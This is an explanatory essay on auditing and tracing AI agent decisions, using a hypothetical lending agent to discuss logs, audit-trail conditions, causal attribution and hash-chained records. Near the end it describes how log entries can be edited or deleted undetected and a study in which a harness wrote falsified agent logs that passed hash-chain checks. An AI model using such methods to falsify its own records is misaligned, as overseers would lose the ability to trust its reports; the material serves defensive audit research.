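# Auditability, decision traceability and measurement as conditions for governing AI systems

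## What it means to trace, audit and monitor an AI decision

Auditability means that a system produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for someone to examine its behaviour against a stated standard. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct how a particular result came about. Accountants and aircraft engineers worked with both ideas for decades before anyone applied them to machine learning. These ideas matter to AI governance because companies and public bodies now use software to help make decisions about credit, medical care and jobs. Much of that software runs on language models, which learn from large amounts of text and produce text in response to text. When such a decision goes wrong, people who want to correct it or hold someone responsible usually begin with whatever records the system left.

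### A declined loan

Suppose a lender uses an AI agent to process personal loan applications. An agent is software in which a language model chooses the next step and can act on other systems as well as write text. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to another program, such as to look up a record, run a calculation or send a message. A woman applies for a loan, and the agent goes through four steps.

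1. It retrieves her file from the lender's database.
2. It calls a language model, which reads the file and picks out the figures that bear on her ability to repay.
3. It calls a scoring tool with those figures and gets back a credit score.
4. It finds the score below the lender's cut-off and declines the loan.

Suppose too that the file still listed a debt she had paid off, and that nobody had noticed the error when she asked why the lender turned her down.

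She needs a short list of the main reasons, accurate enough for her to dispute them. "Too much existing debt" would be enough, because she could reply that the debt is gone. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2023 that lenders using AI may cite reasons from a sample checklist only if those reasons reflect the factors they actually relied on, according to *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a practitioner's study of agents in finance. In the European Union, a right to an explanation has applied since August 2026, as Mahale notes in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026).

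The reason "too much existing debt" would not help the lender's engineers, since the scoring tool worked correctly on the figures it received. To find which step to repair, they need the file exactly as the agent retrieved it, the language model's input and output text, the figures that reached the scoring tool, and the version of every component. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* reports that most agent frameworks log enough for this kind of debugging, but that in a live financial deployment none could produce an adequate record of reasons for an applicant without additional systems. This is one practitioner's account from one sector, though the underlying point hardly depends on the sample, since a record for finding faults holds different information from a record for giving reasons.

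A regulator who asks why wants to know whether the refusal complied with the law and the lender's own policy, whether the same thing happened to other applicants, and who at the lender is responsible. The old debt matters to the regulator mainly because it suggests that nobody was checking the age of files. The regulator also has a reason, which the engineers mostly lack, to wonder whether somebody has edited the records.

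### Logs, traces and audit trails

All of them will start from the log, the record of events that a system writes automatically as it runs. The log records the trajectory, which Mahale defines as a sequence of steps that ends in a decision, where each step is a model call, a tool call, a retrieval, a read from or write to memory, or a branch. The agent's four steps form a trajectory. The lender's log might hold all of it, or only four timestamped lines without the figures sent to the scoring tool. In the second case, the engineers would know that the agent called the tool but would have no way to find the old debt.

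An audit trail records more than a log does and carries stronger guarantees. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines it as a chronological, tamper-evident record that ties technical events (which data, which model version, which test results) to decisions by people (who approved a release, who waived a check). One of the paper's scenarios resembles the loan case. A bank deploys an assistant, BankGPT, to answer mortgage questions, and months later a customer complains that it recommended a product which the bank's underwriters then judged unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was live, which prompt templates (the standing instructions around each customer's question) were active, what approvals covered the deployment, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many organisations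 those facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, which makes a coherent timeline hard to assemble. Model cards, the short public summaries of what a model is for and how it performed in tests, don't provide that timeline because each describes a single moment.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Agents* that the events Ojewale and colleagues list cover a model's training, release and monitoring, but not the tool calls, retries and hand-offs that make up an agent's run. The lender would need both an audit trail to show who put this version of the agent into service and a log to show what the agent did with her file.

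Engineers use a separate term, observability, for how well they can see what running software is doing. *Traccia* (2026), which describes a governance platform for AI systems, lists its components as logs, metrics and traces. A trace breaks one execution into nested units called spans, one for each operation, and links each span to the one that started it. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that agent observability tools produce these traces, mostly for developers and mostly within a single application.

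Nian and colleagues argue that a system can be observable without being auditable. A dashboard can display every prompt and tool name but omit approvals or the caller's identity, or leave the record open to editing. In any of these cases, an auditor cannot decide whether the run broke a rule. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) make the more modest point in *LEDGER* that even when every event is visible, a reviewer still has to work out which events matter for the conclusion at hand.

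The terms used in tracing can also mislead. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* describes tracing as capturing "causal context", meaning the links between parent and child spans. Those links show that the agent invoked the scoring tool, but not whether the loan would have been approved with a different file.

### Traceability and explanation

Decision traceability is the ability to reconstruct the steps that led to a particular decision and link it to the inputs, system versions and people involved. With it, the lender could trace its refusal of the woman's application back to her file as it stood that morning, the model version, the cut-off in force and the manager who set it.

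Standards bodies use the word "traceability" on its own more loosely. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) collects several definitions. One, from the international software-engineering standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, defines traceability as the degree to which someone can establish a relationship between two or more items, such as a requirement and its test. A lender could partly meet this definition with a ticket number that connects each software release to a request for change, and still be unable to reconstruct any refusal. The paper also distinguishes traceability from provenance, which concerns where a thing came from, and from justifiability, which concerns whether the evidence available at the time warranted a step such as moving an AI system from testing into use. Only an assessment of justifiability can conclude that the step was unwarranted, so the lender may know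 exactly where its scoring tool came from and how it connects to everything else, and still find that nobody had grounds to put it into service.

Traceability is different from explanation, which usually means an account of why something happened that the person asking can understand. The lender can have either without the other. Its records might contain every word that entered and left the language model, yet nobody might be able to tell why the model picked out the old debt and passed over two years of punctual repayments, because the model turns input into output through calculations over billions of numbers. Or the lender might send her a clear letter citing "insufficient income", a reason that a clerk took from a template. Tools that search an agent's history for the sources behind an action do not explain the model's choice either. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned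 Attribution* (2026), which presents one such tool, warns that the chains it recovers describe the observable history and do not establish causal mechanisms inside the model or assign responsibility to anyone.

### Audits, accountability and monitoring

An audit is a structured examination of a system's behaviour or development against a stated standard. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) quotes a software standard from the engineering association IEEE that also requires the evaluation to be independent. An auditor of the loan agent might take 500 refusals from the last quarter and check each against a rule that no file may be more than 30 days old. If the log omits the files' dates, the auditor cannot complete the check, even if the agent followed the rule.

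Accountability has a narrower and a wider sense. Raji and colleagues define it as being answerable for a system and its effects, and they assign it to organisations because an algorithm is neither a moral nor a legal agent. If the lender bought its agent from a software company, EU law would call the company the provider and the lender the deployer, and each would have something to answer for. Ojewale and colleagues add that somebody must be able to question the responsible party and that consequences must be possible. Nian and colleagues require only that an auditor can determine whether the system complied and assign responsibility for violations, and they conclude that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability".

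That conclusion follows almost by logic from their own definition, since an auditor needs evidence to determine compliance. It is open to dispute on the wider definition. For example, a legislature could make the lender compensate every creditworthy applicant it refuses. A court would then need to know that an applicant was creditworthy and that the lender refused her, and neither fact depends on the agent's log.

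Post-deployment monitoring is the continuing measurement of a system and its effects once it is in use. It mostly uses aggregate figures. The lender might track the weekly share of applications it refuses, or the share of refusals it reverses on appeal. If refusals jump from 20 to 30 per cent in the week after a model update, monitoring will show the change without anyone having to reconstruct an individual decision. But it would not help the woman with the old debt, and a fault that affects one applicant in ten thousand would not visibly change the figures.

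### Where the ideas come from

Much of this vocabulary comes from accountancy. When companies began to automate their books in the 1950s, auditors kept to manual procedures and worked "around the computer". Raji and colleagues recount that this changed in the 1970s, when the Equity Funding Corporation scandal and the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act pushed American companies to build controls into their accounting systems, and auditors had to examine the systems themselves. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then required closer attention to financial reporting and fraud. Accounting standards also rank evidence. Azarang notes that they treat asking people what happened as weak evidence, which auditors should combine with inspecting records or redoing the work, and that they treat undocumented work as not done. An auditor who only interviewed the loan agent's engineers would not meet these standards.

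Traceability came from aerospace and other safety-critical fields, where engineers link each requirement to its source and to the design that meets it. Raji and colleagues noted that this would be hard to apply to machine learning, because it is often difficult to say what a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) mean, let alone which requirement they serve.

Computer scientists, meanwhile, had begun to treat accountability as a supplement to restricting access to data. According to *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021), Weitzner and colleagues suggested building systems that make leaks of personal data easy to trace, so that those responsible can be punished by law. Singh, Cobbe and Norval extended this idea to chains of connected systems and called it "decision provenance". *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) summarises it as covering a decision's inputs, nature and knock-on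 effects across technical and organisational boundaries.

In 2020, Raji and colleagues proposed that AI companies audit their own systems before launch in five stages (scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection), each of which would produce documents. They preferred internal auditors because outside auditors could usually access only a model's outputs. Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) presented traceability as the link between records and accountability. It requires records that establish how a system worked, how it was built and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. This requires much more than reconstructing a trajectory, and it brings part of explanation back into traceability.

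### Current definitions of auditability

An audit before launch cannot examine the woman's refusal, because it does not exist until the agent is in use. Recent definitions differ in how much they emphasize single decisions like this.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of an AI system, and of the processes used to develop, test, deploy and maintain it, to be evaluated systematically and independently against predefined standards. The paper distinguishes this from transparency (whether information about the system is available) and explainability (whether people can understand how it works). Both help, but a system can be auditable without being inherently transparent or explainable. The lender could therefore pass an audit with a language model that nobody understands, provided an independent examiner had the documentation, data and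 logs to assess it. *Statement 4* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI has a similar scope, covering the ability to trace and inspect decisions and processes throughout a system's lifecycle.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on agents that includes auditability among its ten principles. This principle requires that authorized people be able to reconstruct and check what an agent decided and did, both while it runs and afterwards. In the lending case, the lender must be able to reconstruct this particular refusal. Under the guidance, developers should log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Deployers should protect the logs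 against tampering. Separate principles cover which agent acted on whose authority, and whether people can follow an agent's reasoning.

The influence of her file on the refusal differs from the other items on that list because software cannot record it as it happens, the way it can log a tool call. Someone has to work out what the agent would have done with a different file. The companion report lists causal attribution (establishing which step made a difference to an outcome) among the means to auditability, but its account of the principle describes no method for it.

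### The claim and its two questions

People often use these definitions to make the strong claim that nobody can improve or control an AI system, or hold anyone to account for it, unless someone can reconstruct what the system did and establish what caused it. Reconstruction depends on what the lender has recorded. Nian and colleagues propose five conditions for an auditable record, and EU law will require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs from December 2027.

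Such a record may not show what caused a decision. Mahale observes that nobody has established what an agent's records would have to contain to make causal attribution possible. The lender's log could include the retrieval, the model call, the score and the refusal, all complete and in order, and still not show whether the applicant would have got the loan with an up-to-date file, because the system never ran with that file.

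## The argument that control requires tracing decisions to their causes

How much it matters that a complete log may not reveal a decision's cause depends on an argument that people who call for traceability often leave implicit:

1. Governing a system requires noticing when it departs from what people want of it.
2. Correcting a departure requires knowing what produced it.
3. Knowing what produced it requires a record made at the time.
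4. So without such records, nobody can improve or control the system.

This conclusion is much broader than Nian and colleagues' claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. They accept that software can prevent harm by blocking an action as it happens, and they want records so that someone can establish compliance afterwards. The argument above holds that prevention and improvement also require records. It also assumes that governing consists of noticing and correcting faults, so any way of governing that skips either step counts against the argument.

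### Limits that work without observation

The lender could give its agent credentials to read customer files but not to change them, and no tool for sending money. It could let the agent approve loans of up to $5,000 and make it pass larger applications to a person. These limits hold even when nobody reviews the agent's decisions, and the lender doesn't need to know why the agent tried to exceed them.

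With conventional software, engineers can sometimes prove that a limit will hold. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes software verification, which produces a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property under all conditions. Researchers have verified entire operating systems this way. Under Rice's theorem, however, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has a given nontrivial property. In practice, verification works best on programs whose designers planned for it. That is a reason to put the $5,000 limit in a small conventional program that checks each of the agent's tool calls, rather than in the language model's instructions.

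However, a limit only prevents harms that someone foresaw and could describe. Kroll and colleagues point out that a verified program matches its specification, which may be unlawful or bad policy. The agent broke no limit when it refused the woman's application, since declining loans was part of its job. The lender could forbid the agent to decline anyone, but people would then have to handle every doubtful application.

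Premise 1 is therefore too strong as a claim about governing in general, but it holds for mistakes an agent makes within its permissions. Even then, a weekly count of refusals can reveal some mistakes without anyone looking at individual decisions.

### Correcting a fault without knowing its cause

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism remains uncertain. *“Just” accuracy?*, an article on fairness in medical AI, discusses the argument that, since doctors already rely on treatments they cannot explain, empirically supported accuracy matters most in a medical AI system. Explanations can even do harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible, on the theory that this made cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the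 theory was false.

A drug trial does establish something causal. If researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo, a large enough difference between the groups probably comes from the drug. Doctors may still not know how the drug works, and often they don't know what causes the illness either. The lender could run a similar trial by sending a random half of its applications to an agent with revised instructions. If reviewers reversed fewer of that agent's refusals, the lender could adopt the new instructions without knowing why the old ones did worse. Premise 2 is therefore false as written, because correcting a fault requires evidence that the correction works, not knowledge of what caused the fault.

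Critics of the medical comparison reply that trials of AI models are less informative than trials of drugs. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, reports the objection that people often assume a drug's measured effect will carry over to ordinary practice, whereas a model may perform badly even in another hospital in the same city because the data there differ. This is a good reason for the lender not to rely on its supplier's test results, but the lender can address the problem by repeating the test on its own applicants, without tracing decisions to their causes.

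*Stop comparing spells*, a defence of reasoning about mechanisms in medicine, argues that opaque models fail silently when they are used on a new population, and that medicine is coming to depend on methods it cannot repair. Retesting would probably catch a failure that affected many people, but it would help much less with a rare one, because a trial needs a very large number of cases to detect a small change in a rare event.

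Machine learning also corrects errors without explaining them. During training, a developer runs a model on examples with known answers and measures its average error, L. Software then calculates how L would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly, and adjusts every weight w in the direction that lowers the error:

w_new = w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the adjustment. After many rounds the model usually makes fewer errors, even if nobody has found out why it got any particular example wrong.

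Training does require records of the inputs and the right answers. For loans, the right answer is whether the applicant would have repaid, which the lender never learns about people it refused. The average error can also fall while a rare type of error becomes more common. Training the language model would not have fixed the woman's case, because the fault was in the file.

Strict liability can also get faults corrected without a regulator knowing their causes. Under this rule, a firm pays for the harm it does even if it took reasonable care. A lender that owed compensation for each wrongful refusal would have a reason to look for faults that no regulator could see.

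There is little direct evidence that this would work for AI. Kroll and colleagues, who take no position on which liability rules should apply, observed that industry was adopting software verification especially in safety-critical sectors and where liability was strong. This fits the idea, but danger and liability tend to go together, so it is hard to tell which drove adoption. They also noted that healthcare and carmaking had made little use of verification, even though faulty software in either can injure people.

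Under liability, someone must still find the cause, but that job falls to the firm, which may decide not to look. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses ten people a year because of old debts, each is owed $3,000, and a repair costs $200,000. For several years, the lender would spend less by paying the $30,000 a year than by making the repair, and it would pay even less if some of the ten never learned that their refusal was a mistake.

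### What the good regulator theorem proves

Cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, seems to give Premise 2 some mathematical support. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that regulating a system requires modelling it. If they were right, it would seem to follow that nobody can control an AI system without understanding how it produces its decisions.

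They consider a regulator that responds to a system. The system's state s and the regulator's action r together determine an outcome z. Regulation is successful, on their definition, when the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by their entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of each outcome, and H(Z) is zero when the same outcome always occurs.

A regulator that is optimal in this sense must respond to a given state only with actions that lead to the same outcome. If its actions led to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by choosing the action with the more common outcome a little more often, so it would not be optimal. Conant and Ashby then keep only one response for each state, which leaves a rule, h: S → R, that assigns a single action to every state. They call this simplest optimal regulator a model of the system because its actions are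 the system's states mapped through h.

This is a very weak sense of "model". If the outcome to be regulated is the lending decision, a lender that refuses everybody is an optimal regulator, because its outcomes never vary. Its rule assigns the same action to every applicant, so it qualifies as a model of the applicants without holding any information about them. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, similarly objects that the definition covers systems that use no internal model, and that the theorem is therefore not even evidence that an agent needs one.

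Conant and Ashby acknowledged that regulators that are not models could be just as successful, but would be more complicated than necessary. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a post that proposes a stronger version, adds that the original proof shows only that the regulator is equivalent to one that first works out the values of the system's variables and then acts on them. The actual regulator need not do this internally.

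*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result with a different notion of model. Whenever an agent can keep itself and its environment within an acceptable set of states, an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about the environment and updating them in response to what it senses. But these beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer chooses to interpret the agent.

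Even a much stronger theorem of this kind would not prove premise 2, because these results concern how a regulator's actions relate to the state of the system it regulates. Premise 2 is about explaining a past fault, and a regulator with an excellent model might keep no history.

In a less famous but more relevant part of their paper, Conant and Ashby distinguish regulation that responds to errors from regulation that responds to their causes. A cow's brain raises heat production after its blood cools, but its skin also senses cold air, which lets the body respond before the blood cools. Regulation by error works but always leaves some variation, whereas regulation by cause can in principle be perfect.

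A lender that reverses bad refusals on appeal is regulating by error. If the lender instead made the agent check each file's age before reading it, that would be regulating by cause, and someone would first have to find out that old files lead to bad refusals. This example supports the premise that knowing causes makes better control possible, which is weaker than the original premise.

### Finding a cause after the event

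Contrary to premise 3, finding a cause does not always require a record made at the time, because engineers can find some causes later by experiment. If the lender still has the same agent, its engineers can run the agent on the woman's file with and without the debt and compare the decisions.

Outsiders can also test whether an input affects a system's output. Kroll and colleagues describe a study of online advertising in which researchers changed protected attributes such as gender and showed that this affected which advertisements a user saw, including those for high-paying jobs. The experiment could not identify the mechanism or show whether the result would hold beyond the data in the study. Kroll and colleagues regard this as a general weakness of tests that examine only inputs and outputs. A program may treat two similar inputs differently because of a special rule, because they fall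 into different categories, or because it is very sensitive to small changes.

Later experiments also require the same system. The supplier may have replaced the language model since the refusal, and the lender may have corrected the file. Some machine-learning systems update their rules after every decision, so the system that made the refusal no longer exists by the time someone complains.

Randomness adds another difficulty, because language models often choose their words partly at random and two runs on the same file can end differently. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a decision that depends on a coin weighted to land heads 99 times in 100. If the operator reports tails, nobody can show that the result was improper, because tails was always possible. They propose generating all the random choices from one recorded number, called a seed. Anyone with the seed can then repeat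 the process exactly, as long as it has no other source of randomness. The operator must not control the seed, because it could try different seeds until one gave the result it wanted.

So premise 3 is mostly right about timing, but it doesn't have to mean a step-by-step log. To run an experiment on the loan agent, the lender might need only a copy of the file, the exact version of each component, any answers from outside services, and the seed. A detailed log without these would be less useful for the experiment. If the lender only wants to test how the current system treats a certain kind of applicant, it needs no old records.

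### Proving that a procedure was followed

People who want accountable software often ask for transparency, usually meaning disclosure of its source code and data. Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. A machine-learning system's code shows how the system learns but not the rule it learned. Even if the rule is public, an applicant may wonder whether anyone actually applied it to her. Disclosure can also expose private financial data or help tax cheats avoid whatever triggers an audit.

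Their alternative is to prove what they call procedural regularity, meaning that the operator fixed its rules in advance and applied them consistently. This relies on two cryptographic tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. To commit to a file, the lender publishes a short string computed from it. The string reveals nothing about the file, but the lender cannot later substitute a different file that matches the string. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

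For each application, the lender would make three commitments:

- A, to the decision rule;
- B, to the applicant's data;
- C, to the outcome.

The lender would then publish a zero-knowledge proof that applying A to B gives C. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the rule or the applicant's data. If the applicant challenged the decision, a court could order the lender to open the envelopes. The same technique can prove some properties of the rule itself, for example that her credit score would have been the same if the file had listed the opposite gender.

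The method would give the woman good evidence that the lender had not singled her out. It would not reveal the mistake, because the lender did apply its rule to the data in her file, including the debt she had already paid. Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy. Pauline Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, responds that technical tools cannot guarantee the absence of bias, because bias often comes from broader social processes rather than from the code.

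Kroll and colleagues warn that their methods can be inefficient for some applications, and they want designers to build the methods in from the start. The methods would be hard to apply to an agent that consults outside services, because its decisions are reproducible only if the lender records what those services returned.

An outsider can verify that a lender followed its rules without reconstructing the agent's steps or learning why the rules produced their result. But the lender has to make its commitments before any dispute, so this verification still depends on evidence from the time of the decision.

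### Four aims for the loan agent

Because every premise has exceptions, the conclusion cannot hold for governing in general. It may still hold for particular aims that require a causal trace, meaning a record of the agent's steps and evidence of which steps made a difference.

Suppose the lender handles 100,000 applications a year and wants to improve average accuracy. It can test two versions of the agent on past loans and keep the one that better predicts who repaid. It could also approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, to learn whether they repay. The lender needs reliable records of applications and repayments for this, but it doesn't need a causal trace of any decision. A trace might suggest what to change, though the lender would still have to test the change.

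Repairing the old-debt fault is different. If the fault affects one application in 10,000, there will be about ten cases a year, and removing it would lower the overall rate of wrong decisions by only 0.01 percentage points. The engineers might guess correctly that refreshing every file before the agent reads it would fix the fault, but they might just as easily blame the language model, the scoring tool or the cut-off.

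Without a causal trace, the engineers could repair a rare fault like this one only by luck or by testing very large samples. To be 95 per cent confident that a guessed repair had reduced the fault to fewer than one application in 10,000, they would need to check about 30,000 ordinary applications in a row without finding it. With a causal trace, a single case could be enough to identify the fault. The engineers would see the debt in the file, remove it, rerun the later steps and find that the agent approved the loan. They would still need some ordinary testing to make sure that the repair caused no new problems.

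The lender can stop the agent without knowing what caused its decisions. It can revoke the agent's credentials as soon as refusals jump from 20 to 30 per cent, and investigate later. To do this, it needs a way to detect the jump and a reliable way to shut the agent off. If it wants people to review recent decisions, an ordinary log would provide the list. The cause matters when the lender considers turning the agent back on, but even then it could return to an earlier version that had worked well.

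Answering the woman does require some causal evidence. Suppose the cut-off is a score of 600 and she scored 580. If she would have scored 620 without the debt, "too much existing debt" is a true and useful reason. If she would have scored 590, the debt lowered her score but did not decide the outcome. She might get the file corrected, apply again and be refused again.

To tell these cases apart, the lender has to know what would have happened with a different file, but not what went on inside the language model. The comparison with medicine is weaker here because an applicant can't contest a refusal without knowing what to contest, whereas a patient can benefit from a drug that nobody understands. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness requires explainability in medicine too, when AI helps to allocate scarce resources.

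The lender could also correct wrong refusals without explaining them, by having a person reconsider every refusal on a fresh file. The applicant might then get her loan and never learn about the old debt. But if she asks why she was refused, the lender needs the version of the file that the agent read. If the database has overwritten that version, the lender can run the agent on the corrected file and get an approval, but it won't know whether the debt or some other entry in the old file caused the refusal.

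## What a record must contain before it can be audited

The overwritten file shows that a log can list every step of a decision and still be no use to the person asking about it. Nian and colleagues tried to work out what any agent's record would have to contain, and they started from the verdict an auditor wants to reach at the end. They write it as five slots:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under examination, c is the context in which it happened, ν is "comply" or "violate" under a stated policy, r is the person or component responsible, and σ is whatever protects the record from alteration. Each element needs its own kind of evidence, so there are five conditions.

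### The five conditions

Action recoverability fills s, and if s is empty, the auditor has no definite action to judge. The record must include the actions that matter, in enough detail for someone to reconstruct them. Nian and colleagues measure coverage and detail separately, because a log can list every action and describe each one badly. If reconstructing a tool call takes five fields and the lender's log keeps only the time, it covers 100 per cent of the calls but holds only 20 per cent of the fields an auditor needs for each one.

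Lifecycle coverage fills c. Suppose the scoring tool first returned 610, which would have got the woman her loan, but the connection dropped, so the agent retried and got 580. A log that kept only the last attempt would make this look like an ordinary refusal. Nian and colleagues report that current tools rarely mark retries, approvals and hand-offs as separate phases. They also concede that their measure cannot distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded.

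For policy checkability, the record must include, in ν, the facts that the lender's rules refer to. Without them, an auditor could describe the refusal in detail but couldn't tell whether it broke a rule.

Responsibility attribution, r, is a chain from whatever carried out the action back to the person who started it. If the chain is broken, the auditor may establish a violation without knowing whether the lender, its software supplier or a credit bureau is responsible.

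The σ slot covers evidence integrity, which Nian and colleagues grade on four levels: no protection, an append-only log, a hash-chained log, and a digitally signed log. If σ is empty, someone may have edited anything in the other four slots before the audit.

### Whether an audit needs all five

Nian and colleagues claim that these conditions are jointly necessary for a defensible audit. This follows from their definition of the verdict, which is incomplete or untrustworthy if any slot is empty. But many useful audits need less. To check 500 refusals against the rule that no file may be more than 30 days old, an auditor needs only two dates for each refusal. She could report that 40 of them broke the rule even if she didn't know who was responsible, and the lender could start refreshing its files the next day.

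The formal definition is also looser than the claim. It allows each deployment to have its own minimum for each condition, and Nian and colleagues give no guidance on how to choose it. A lender could set the minimum for evidence integrity at "none", and then the condition would require nothing.

The case for integrity also assumes that the auditor reaches her verdict from the record alone, as the definition of accountability in *Auditable Agents* does. Auditors usually check other sources too. An unsigned log that matches the credit bureau's own records, which the lender cannot edit, may be better evidence than a signed log with nothing to compare it to.

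The list may also be too short. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof that five conditions are enough. They count speed as part of policy checkability and treat privacy as a limit on how people collect evidence. But no slot records whether the old debt changed the outcome. Slot r identifies who acted and on whose behalf, but Nian and colleagues describe tracing who caused an outcome across a chain of agents as largely unsolved.

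### When no amount of logging settles the question

Suppose the lender requires human approval before any refusal. To check whether a refusal complied, an auditor needs four fields: the refusal, its time, the approval and the approval's time. Nian and colleagues prove that an auditor cannot decide whether a policy was followed if any required field is missing from every relevant log entry.

The lender's log holds the retrieval, the figures, the score and the refusal, each with a time, but it has no field for approvals. The rule is therefore undecidable for the woman's refusal and for every other refusal the agent has made. Nian and colleagues say that this is not a deep result, and the proof is little more than the definition of "decidable". In practice, though, it means the lender can't make up for the missing field by logging more of everything else.

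Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explain the reason with two possible histories of the same month. In one, a manager approved every refusal by telephone, and in the other, nobody approved any. The agent's log is identical in both, so any method of reading it must return the same answer for both, and an answer of "comply" or "violate" would be wrong in one of them. Both histories would remain possible even if the log had ten million more entries of the same kinds.

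Indirect evidence can sometimes help. If the agent declined the loan 50 milliseconds after it received the score, nobody could have read the application in between. That would show a violation if the rule requires a person to consider each case, but not if a manager may approve a batch in advance. An audit can't be more reliable than the list of required fields, and the lender can't draw up that list until it has worded the rule precisely.

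Adding an approval field raises the question of who fills it in. Zhao and colleagues describe an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approved every external email its agent sent in a month. For one email, the agent's chat window logged a user's confirmation, and the mail gateway logged the delivery. But the firm's policy required a permission issued by a separate authorization server, and that server's log had none for the email. If the log is complete, this one email is enough to contradict the firm's claim. For another email, the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. Zhao and colleagues count that email as undecidable because the server may have issued a permission whose record was lost.

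Supporting a claim takes much more evidence than refuting it. If the lender refused 20,000 people last year, one refusal without an approval would disprove the claim that a person approves every refusal. Finding 20,000 approved refusals would prove it only if the auditor also knew that there were no others. She might check this by counting the refusal letters that left the lender's mail system.

Even a perfect approval record does not show whether the manager read or understood the file. Nian and colleagues also restrict their result to rules that a program can check, which excludes a rule like "Treat applicants fairly" no matter what fields the log contains.

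### How hash chains and signatures work

Much of the technical work on audit logs concerns evidence integrity. Its basic tool is a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always produces the same string, a tiny change produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts that produce the same string.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for authorizing what agents do, computes the hash of entry n as follows:

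hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, n, contentₙ)

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. Three entries from the lender's log might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieved file, last updated March 2024 | 0000 | a41f |
| 2 | Scoring tool returned 580 | a41f | 9c07 |
| 3 | Declined the loan | 9c07 | e2b8 |

Now suppose an employee wants to hide that the file was out of date.

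1. He changes "March 2024" to "March 2026" in entry 1. An auditor recomputes the hash of that entry and gets 77d3, which does not match a41f.
2. He replaces a41f with 77d3. Entry 1 now passes, but entry 2 still gives a41f as the previous hash, so the chain breaks there.
3. He recalculates the hashes of all three entries. The whole chain now passes, and only somebody who had kept the old final hash, e2b8, would notice.

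A digital signature makes the last step harder. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key to produce a signature for each entry, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the entry. The employee can still recalculate the hashes, but he can't sign the new entries without the private key.

However, the lender has the key and could rewrite and re-sign everything. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log kept within the operator's own systems still requires people to trust the operator. The usual remedy is to regularly send the latest hash somewhere the lender can't alter it, such as a public timestamping service. If a regulator already holds e2b8, the lender can't replace the three entries undetected.

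An outside copy of the hash also reveals a simpler form of tampering, which is deleting entries from the end of the chain. If the lender deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test in which a signed chain revealed every change to an entry's identity, model, time or tool but did not reveal deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

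These methods are much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces them to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents and to Schneier and Kelsey's on protecting logs kept on untrusted machines. They can also allow personal data to be deleted. The chain in *aiAuthZ* covers a hash of the sensitive content rather than the content itself, so an operator can erase the content when a retention period ends and the chain still passes verification. The lender could then prove when it refused the woman but could no longer look up which debts were in her file.

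### A sealed record can still be false

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote. If the scoring tool returned 620 and the log entry gave 580, the chain would preserve 580.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a coding agent's harness, the software that runs the model, carries out its tool calls and writes the log. They then made the harness write false logs in 28 runs, and the hash chain check passed all 28 logs. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced.

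Careful reading did not solve the problem either. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, one language model detected 49 per cent of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the originals. Another detected 85 per cent but wrongly flagged 42 per cent of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority vote, detected 37 per cent of the alterations.

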